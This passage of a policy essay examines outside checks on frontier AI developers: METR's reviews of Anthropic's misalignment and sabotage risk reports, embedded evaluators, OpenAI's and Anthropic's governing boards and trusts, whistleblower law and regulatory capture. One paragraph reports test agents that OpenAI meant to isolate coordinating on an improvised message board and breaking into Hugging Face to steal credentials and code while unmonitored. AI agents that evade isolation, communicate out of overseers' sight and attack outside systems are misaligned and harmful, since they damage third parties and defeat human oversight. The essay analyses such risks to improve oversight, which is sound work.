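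A serious failure would lead to a public review of how the manager made the decision, including whether they had answered the warning in writing. Reviewers would not blame a manager for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Otherwise people would avoid difficult decisions, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date.

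The supervisor would be a team inside the company with an employee's access but outside funding. Concerns would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If that failed, the supervisor could stop any action on a short published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest listing training runs that use more than a stated amount of computing power, releases of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

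The published times would show whether checking is falling behind. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and a thorough review takes four. A single review team would complete three reviews a year while the developer built four models. A second team could clear the backlog, but each review would still finish a month after the next model was ready.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" to mean the questions that developers carry over from one generation to the next. They want each developer to state in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step, and to publish any exception. They don't treat a review that takes longer than training as a sign of danger in itself, since a review's length doesn't show how good it is.

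A developer could start publishing its decision records and its times next week without anyone's permission. The power to stop would require a contract with an outside body, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that only a law would make it last. They looked at fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule. This is encouraging, but the list includes only rules that survived, so we can't tell from it how many similar beginnings failed.

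A supervisor with these powers would reduce a developer's autonomy more than an auditor would, because starting a large training run is a research decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues move some way from independent checking towards public authority, but they rely on a contract instead of a statute.

### How checking works now

Most outside assessments of AI systems use only public information and products that anyone can buy, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer shares more, a private contract usually sets the terms. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

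METR has done much of the published work. In 2024 it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Since then it has tested models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents inside their companies.

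METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received unredacted drafts from Anthropic but still had to assume on many points that the company was answering in good faith.

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because later evidence supported that conclusion. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. In a second review, METR anticipated corrections to Anthropic's report, so a checker without formal powers can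 apparently still get a company to revise a report.

METR has also found new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review, which covers the misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is a good test of what a checker can add. Anthropic published the 186-page report in August, and it covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including one that only its own staff could use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

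Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, and that the misaligned behaviour it already knows about would do little harm. It thinks it is very unlikely to have overlooked a severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The safeguards offer the least assurance where they matter most. Anthropic thinks it "likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment was known or appeared only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment was severe and pervasive and Anthropic had overlooked it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether such a misalignment exists and how much damage the model could do.

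In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. The internal version also included examples withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

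The reviewers' reasons matter more than their agreement with the "low" rating. Models become more capable every few months, so a conclusion that depends on the models' current limitations may not last long. Anthropic would need better safeguards, or better evidence of alignment, to reach the same conclusion about a much stronger model. Somebody who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

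Jurkovic and colleagues could judge what Anthropic had written but could not search the company's records for anything it had left out. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept their conclusions.

The review came out 97 days after the end of the period the report covered. By then, METR had published its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to measure this delay.

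### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic changed the terms shortly before that review appeared. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has provided the team's six members with equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company has given up its veto over publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

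Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face. Altman made the same promise of access for OpenAI in September, but there is little public detail about how OpenAI is carrying it out.

Two reports of 5 November, for which Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, already showed the benefits and limits of deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI research, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold meant to give Anthropic an early warning. Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion from public information.

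The companion report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, a respectable reason that also suits its commercial interests. METR could list the kinds of important evidence it was not allowed to discuss, but readers still can't check how it got from the evidence to its conclusions, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

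Outside scrutiny can also help before a checker reaches any conclusions. Anthropic's first search for cases where its models had broken into real systems missed some relevant records. The company found them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and they led it to a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. If METR's six employees had split the flagged transcripts and spent a minute on each, every employee would have needed nearly 13 years of full-time work. Embedded evaluators will therefore have to rely on AI and the company's own search tools for much of what they see. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable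 tests matter as well as access.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has tried a different kind of outside check on its social networks. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, consists of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds the board through a trust, with an initial $130 million, and cannot dismiss a member for an unwelcome decision. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it only has to reply publicly to the board's policy recommendations.

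Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a single post, but Meta controls the rules that apply to billions of posts. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, and Meta refused. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily.

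A similar body for AI would need power over general decisions, because a developer makes few decisions as small as removing one post. It would also find compliance harder to check, because only people inside a developer can see whether it has changed its monitoring, whereas anybody can see whether a post has been removed.

The board also had trouble getting information. Meta, then called Facebook, told the board that a programme giving special treatment to prominent users affected only a small number of decisions. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the programme covered millions of people. The board then complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming. The newspaper's evidence came from Frances Haugen, a former employee who had copied internal documents.

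### Legal protection for staff who report dangers

Checkers will sometimes depend on people like Haugen, because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. But employees can lose their jobs or shares for speaking. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

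Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but a developer can take a serious risk without breaking the law. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers from punishing employees for telling the authorities, or certain people within the company, that they reasonably believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously and must give the person who reported monthly updates on the company's response.

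The protection is still narrow. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may not qualify. It does not cover contractors or warnings to the press. An employee who notices a weakness in monitoring may also be unable to connect it to harm large enough to count as a catastrophe under the law.

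A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect contractors too. In the European Union, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. None of these rules names METR or any other private evaluator as a protected place to take a concern. A developer could fix this by promising in writing that staff may speak freely to its embedded evaluators.

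### Who pays, who can dismiss and what a disagreement changes

A checker's independence depends on what it can lose by being critical. The table compares two existing arrangements with the two proposals.

| Checker | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement | What a disagreement leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funders | Anthropic | A published report, possibly with redactions |
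| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta, by providing no more money | A binding ruling on one post, or a public reply from Meta |
| Brundage and colleagues' auditors | Probably the developer at first | The developer, within standard terms | A report to the board and the public, and sometimes to regulators |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | A fund shared by all participating developers | Not the developer | An order to stop |

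An auditor's independence is most at risk when the developer both pays the auditor and can dismiss it. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $10 million a year under a contract expected to last another five years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. The report would then cost the auditor $15 million on average, so the auditor may soften it without being asked. If the same money came from a compulsory levy and only a regulator could replace the auditor, the developer would have far less influence. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited.

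METR doesn't need fees from any developer, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its independence would be weaker if its main donors owned a lot of shares in the companies it reviews. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. Accenture is a more doubtful choice, because in December 2025 it set up a business group with Anthropic to help Accenture's clients use Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but a damaging report about Claude could cost it some sales.

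The bigger problem is that a developer can dismiss its checker. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

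Gyges wrote in September, and METR's reviews since then are some evidence that it doesn't go easy on Anthropic. It called one report far from adequate and thought that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But neither finding obviously cost Anthropic much money, so we don't know how either side would behave if one did. Personal ties are hard to avoid while so few people understand frontier models, and a rule as strict as the accountants' might exclude many of the best evaluators. Removing Anthropic's power to end the arrangement would be easier than banning them. Amodei has promised permanent access, and a long contract that only an outside body could terminate would give that promise some legal force.

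When METR disagrees with Anthropic, it can publish its view, but Anthropic can proceed anyway. The disagreement may still have consequences if others act on it. Customers may hesitate, shareholders may ask whether the prospectus misled them, and California's attorney general may ask whether the company broke its own safety framework. Checkers are much more useful where a regulator or a court can act on their findings. Where neither can, an approving review may reassure the public more than it should.

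The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe could act without waiting for anyone else. But a developer could decline to renew the contract, or break it and pay damages if the model was valuable enough. The supervisor would also be making decisions for the public without having been elected to do so, and it might be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the question of who supervises the supervisor has no final answer.

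### Where the four views part

These arguments about independent checkers depend on how institutions behave. The reliability of Anthropic's promise to its evaluators depends on the people within the company who can enforce it. The same is true of its other safety promises, so the case for leaving judgement with developers requires boards and trusts to resist founders or investors who want to go faster.

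The case for public authority depends on regulators staying independent of the companies they regulate. If the industry captures its regulators, a licence will only give official approval to what developers already wanted to do. Those who prefer markets and courts worry more that officials with the power to block models will use it for political or military ends. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how often governments have already misused their power over developers.

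All four views also need experts who judge independently but still answer to somebody, whether they work for a developer, a court, an agency or an evaluator. Older institutions have long tried to combine independence with accountability, and their record can show whether experts usually stay independent when they are held accountable, and under what conditions.

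## Do boards and trusts hold against founders and investors?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a mission guardian, a body without a financial stake that can overrule or replace a company's directors to protect the company's stated mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which fits the definition less well because it owns about a quarter of the company, though its directors cannot keep the proceeds.

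Both guardians have strong legal powers, but it matters more whether they can use them against a chief executive, founders or investors who want something else. Most of the evidence on this comes from OpenAI.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

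The OpenAI board's power to dismiss Altman was limited by its need for employees who would work for his successor. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Many also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, Microsoft might have employed most of OpenAI's researchers, with no nonprofit overseeing them. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

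An independent review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from worries about safety, although people often describe it as a dispute about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model, but better evidence about what happens when a board removes a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep. The directors also gave the staff almost no explanation, and a board that could point to a failed safety test might have kept the support of more researchers.

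### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have run charitable projects in health, education and science, while a separate company ran everything else. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could object. The beneficiaries they represent here are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

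In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, in exchange for 20 concessions. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure until 2025 | First proposal | Final arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
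| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Yes, over the nonprofit and the agreed concessions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap on investors' returns | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus more shares if the company's shares rise tenfold in value within 15 years |

The most important concession in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

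The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement over how much that is.

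Much of this depends on the contract and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, neither of which OpenAI has published. OpenAI also has not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed, because it receives the extra shares only if the company's value grows fast enough.

Not For Private Gain reports that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote, the investors and employees who held 74% of the company in October 2025 could reach two-thirds only if about nine in ten of their shares voted the same way (66.7 ÷ 74 = 0.90). Microsoft, with 27%, could block the attempt alone. The nonprofit would appoint the replacement, so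 investors could not install their own director.

### The committee's record

After an internal group assesses a model, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can then intervene. Its chair, Zico Kolter, revealed the two formal requests for a delay when he testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review.

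No other mission guardian at a frontier developer has publicly shown as much, but these were easy cases, since nobody resisted the requests.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. From 12 May, agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to isolate from each other communicated on an improvised message board. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied some of its private code. OpenAI has systems that monitor its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

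OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee misjudged the danger or never heard of it.

The committee's powers were poorly suited to this incident. Its power to halt a release could not prevent the damage, which the agents did during internal tests. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models, but somebody has to tell it that something is wrong. The memorandum entitles Kolter to any safety information that reaches the company's board. If engineers don't recognise a warning, as happened in May, neither board will hear about it. The duty to consider only the mission applies to directors, but not to the employees who saw no need to stop the test.

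More staff might help the committee, which will struggle to find what the company has missed if it relies on the company for information and has nobody of its own to check it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employs anyone to support the committee, whose members are part-time directors. In September 2026 the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

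### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the nonprofit considered dismissing the company's directors, most of the voters would be judging themselves and their colleagues.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Two bankers who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners, describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

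The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. He joined the safety committee and observes the company's board without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

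Someone who says this in public on the day they join is unlikely to approve releases automatically. But Christiano is one member of a committee, and he asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

OpenAI's first annual public report on progress towards its mission was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and does not seem to have done so by early December. Anthropic (2026) has published a *Public Benefit Report* with closing commentary from its trust, although the company assesses its own progress in it.

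### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic's founders chose their structure, whereas OpenAI repeatedly adapted a nonprofit as it needed more money. Anthropic's five share classes separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
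| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The general vote, in which the founders have a majority, elects the other three. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms without limit.

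The founders helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four trustees Lichtenberg names are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given their backgrounds. The trustees could still hire or consult specialists, but they would have to recognise when they needed specialist advice.

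Outside shareholders have little formal power, although buyers paid about $93.5 billion for the 1.127 billion shares in the listing, at the $83 a share reported by Anthropic (2026). Amazon, which owns 14.6%, and Google, which owns 13.4%, have no general votes either.

Suppliers may have more influence through their contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the year from September 2026. Some contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A long pause that reduced Anthropic's income could make these bills hard to pay, whoever controls the board. Zinner says the contracts do not prove that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. The listing left the company with about $117 billion, so it is not short of money yet.

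If the founders' share lapsed because too few of them remained, ordinary shareholders would elect the three directors the founders now choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all their directors at once. The trust's share has no expiry date.

It is harder to establish who can change or abolish the trust. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found no such provision in the charter that applied shortly before the listing. That charter required the trust's agreement to convert its share into an ordinary one. loops infers that the way to override the trust must be in the trust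 agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

### A disputed release at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn $20 billion in its first six months, but the company's tests cannot rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The founders want to release it now, but the trustees want to wait six months for better tests.

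The trustees cannot directly forbid the release because, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The decision starts with management, and Frazier has seen no explicit rule that would send it to the board. A director would therefore have to raise the matter before the model came out.

If all four directors elected by the trust want to wait, they win by four votes to three and can order the chief executive to hold the model back, and dismiss him if he refuses. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to change this, because it lets them replace only the three directors who already agree with them. If one of the trust's four directors sides with the founders, the board approves the release by four votes to three. The trust could remove that director and elect another, but by then Anthropic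 may have released the model.

A vacancy could change the result. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats that the trust fills was empty. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties, so a three-to-three vote would have meant release.

| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors want to wait | The model waits |
| One of the four sides with the founders | Release, unless the trust replaces that director in time |
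| One of the four seats is empty and the rest of the board is split | Release, under the October charter |
| The founders and employees overrule the trust | Release, if Mowshowitz is right about their powers |
| Outside investors want release, but the founders and the trust do not | The model waits |

Anthropic is therefore well protected from outside investors, but the trust may not be able to resist founders who have the staff's support. OpenAI's staff took the chief executive's side in 2023. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since many joined because they worry about AI, but those who own shares would lose money from the delay, as would the founders. Each founder held about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the listing price, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

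### Ben & Jerry's risk

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think that guardians can have too much power. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), which Gioino describes, is named after a dispute involving the ice cream company.

When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The directors would choose their own successors. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected but could not easily remove them. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the next few months.

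The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business, so the directors could no longer put pressure on Unilever.

The dispute probably accounts for only part of the fall in Unilever's value. In the same week of July 2021, the company warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margin, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. The permanent licence is better evidence for Fried and Reiter's argument, because it harmed the guardians' mission regardless of how much the dispute cost shareholders.

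Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors did not trust Altman to lead the company, but he is still there, while the directors who cared most about safety and several prominent safety researchers have left. Fried suspects that the board's attempt to make OpenAI safer made it less safe overall. If the review was right that Altman's dismissal was not about safety, Fried overstates what the directors were attempting but could still be right about the effect.

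Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's model, as it stood before the listing, because a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried argues that guardians who know this will influence the company without pushing so hard that investors remove them. The investors might then never need to use their power. Fried admits that nobody has tested this at Anthropic, and suggests that others might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

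### Whether a removable guardian can do its job

A guardian is most needed when safety would cost investors a lot of money, which is also when investors have most reason to remove it. Let L be the amount that investors lose from a delay, and R the cost to them of removing the guardian, including bad publicity and staff who resign in protest. Investors will remove the guardian if

L > R

so a guardian that wants to survive will insist only on delays that cost less than R. If R is $5 billion, the guardian can impose a delay that costs $2 billion but not one that costs $20 billion. The models that would earn the most may also be the most dangerous, because the same abilities make them useful and risky. In that case, the guardian gives way when the public most needs it to stand firm. Not For Private Gain makes a related objection to OpenAI's restructuring, arguing that any power of shareholders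 to dismiss directors weakens the nonprofit's control.

But a guardian can lose even if investors have no legal power to remove it. OpenAI's investors had no such power in 2023, and the directors still lost within four days because the staff were ready to leave.

Slowing the removal of directors or trustees may be more useful than forbidding it. OpenAI's shareholders can dismiss only a third of the directors each year and cannot choose the replacements. Anthropic could require a waiting period of several months and a public statement of reasons before anyone overruled its trust. In the example above, a six-month waiting period would give the trustees all the delay they wanted, even if they then lost their powers. Investors with a good case against the trustees could still win, but they would have to argue it in public.

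It also matters who can remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter want investors to have that power so that guardians cannot ruin them. If Mowshowitz has read the new structure correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees can now overrule its trust, but outside shareholders cannot. The power would then help founders who considered the trust inconvenient, but would do little for a pension fund that had lost money because of the trust's caution.

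### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sought more independence after selling the London laboratory to Google in 2014. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused and ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

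DeepMind's founders could bargain only by threatening to leave, because Google already owned the laboratory and was paying for its large losses. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders set up a body to guard the company's mission while they were still in control, and later investors knew about it when they bought in.

A guardian set up early can still lose power later. OpenAI's nonprofit lost much of its control when the company needed more capital. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two prominent people who left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, chose not to have a guardian.

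### How much three cases can show

Fried and Reiter count only three companies whose mission guardians could overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of these guardians have each been in an open conflict, and both lost. Two cases are very little to generalise from. If we assume that the conflicts were independent and that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 37% and 98%.

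Open conflicts are also a biased sample. At Ben & Jerry's the tensions stayed private for two decades, and we don't know how often the directors got their way. Kolter's account of the delays at OpenAI became public through a lawsuit. Counting only open conflicts may miss boards and trusts that win in private, but it also leaves out those that never object.

A broader definition would add some more encouraging cases. Charitable foundations control several large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes. In October 2025 the foundation easily won a disagreement with the board, and the chair and six other directors agreed to leave. The foundation had complained that the board was too slow to respond to changes in the market. The case is therefore good evidence that a guardian with enough votes can overrule a board, but no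 evidence that it will use those votes to slow a company down.

An attorney general can also go to court if the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit neglect its mission, and employees cannot stop an attorney general by threatening to resign. California's attorney general is already investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. But California also gains from OpenAI's success. At the start of the memorandum, the California Attorney General recorded OpenAI's plans for more jobs and tax revenue, and the first agreed term is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

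## Do developers capture their regulators?

California's wish to keep OpenAI's headquarters gives the company some influence over the officials who supervise it, even if it never lobbies them. Regulatory capture goes further, because the regulated industry's influence bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public interest. The case for public authority depends on regulators resisting capture, but people allege capture far more often than they prove it.

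### Why a small industry can beat a large public

The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep new rivals out, hold back competing products or fix prices. Such favours are worth a great deal to a few companies and cost each member of the public very little.

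American limits on imported oil, for example, cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, and those who did would each have one vote, for a representative who also decides on schools, taxes and wars. The oil companies had strong reason to hire lobbyists and raise money for helpful politicians. A representative who refused favours to ten industries would make ten rich enemies and win few votes, because most voters would never hear about it.

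Stigler also explained why industries often prefer rules to cash. The oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies, but new refiners could have claimed a share of the money. Import limits protected existing companies.

In the 1930s American railways were losing business to trucks, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Stigler found that the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less of a threat from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. That rule is hard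 to explain except as a favour to the railways. The looser limits in states with better roads could simply reflect the damage that heavy trucks do to bad roads.

The same arithmetic can apply to AI. Suppose a weaker safety rule saves developers $1 billion a year and costs each of 340 million Americans $10 in added risk. The public loses $3.4 billion, but only the developers have enough at stake to send someone to every meeting. But AI gets far more public attention than oil quotas did, and other groups are organised too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, healthcare, lawyers and media companies among the interests that AI threatens and that might try to sway a central AI regulator. A regulator could therefore also come to favour the industry's opponents.

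### A stricter test for capture

Stigler thought researchers could work out the real purpose of a law from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this because almost any rule benefits somebody. They compare a weak claim of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son, which is reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him.

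Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

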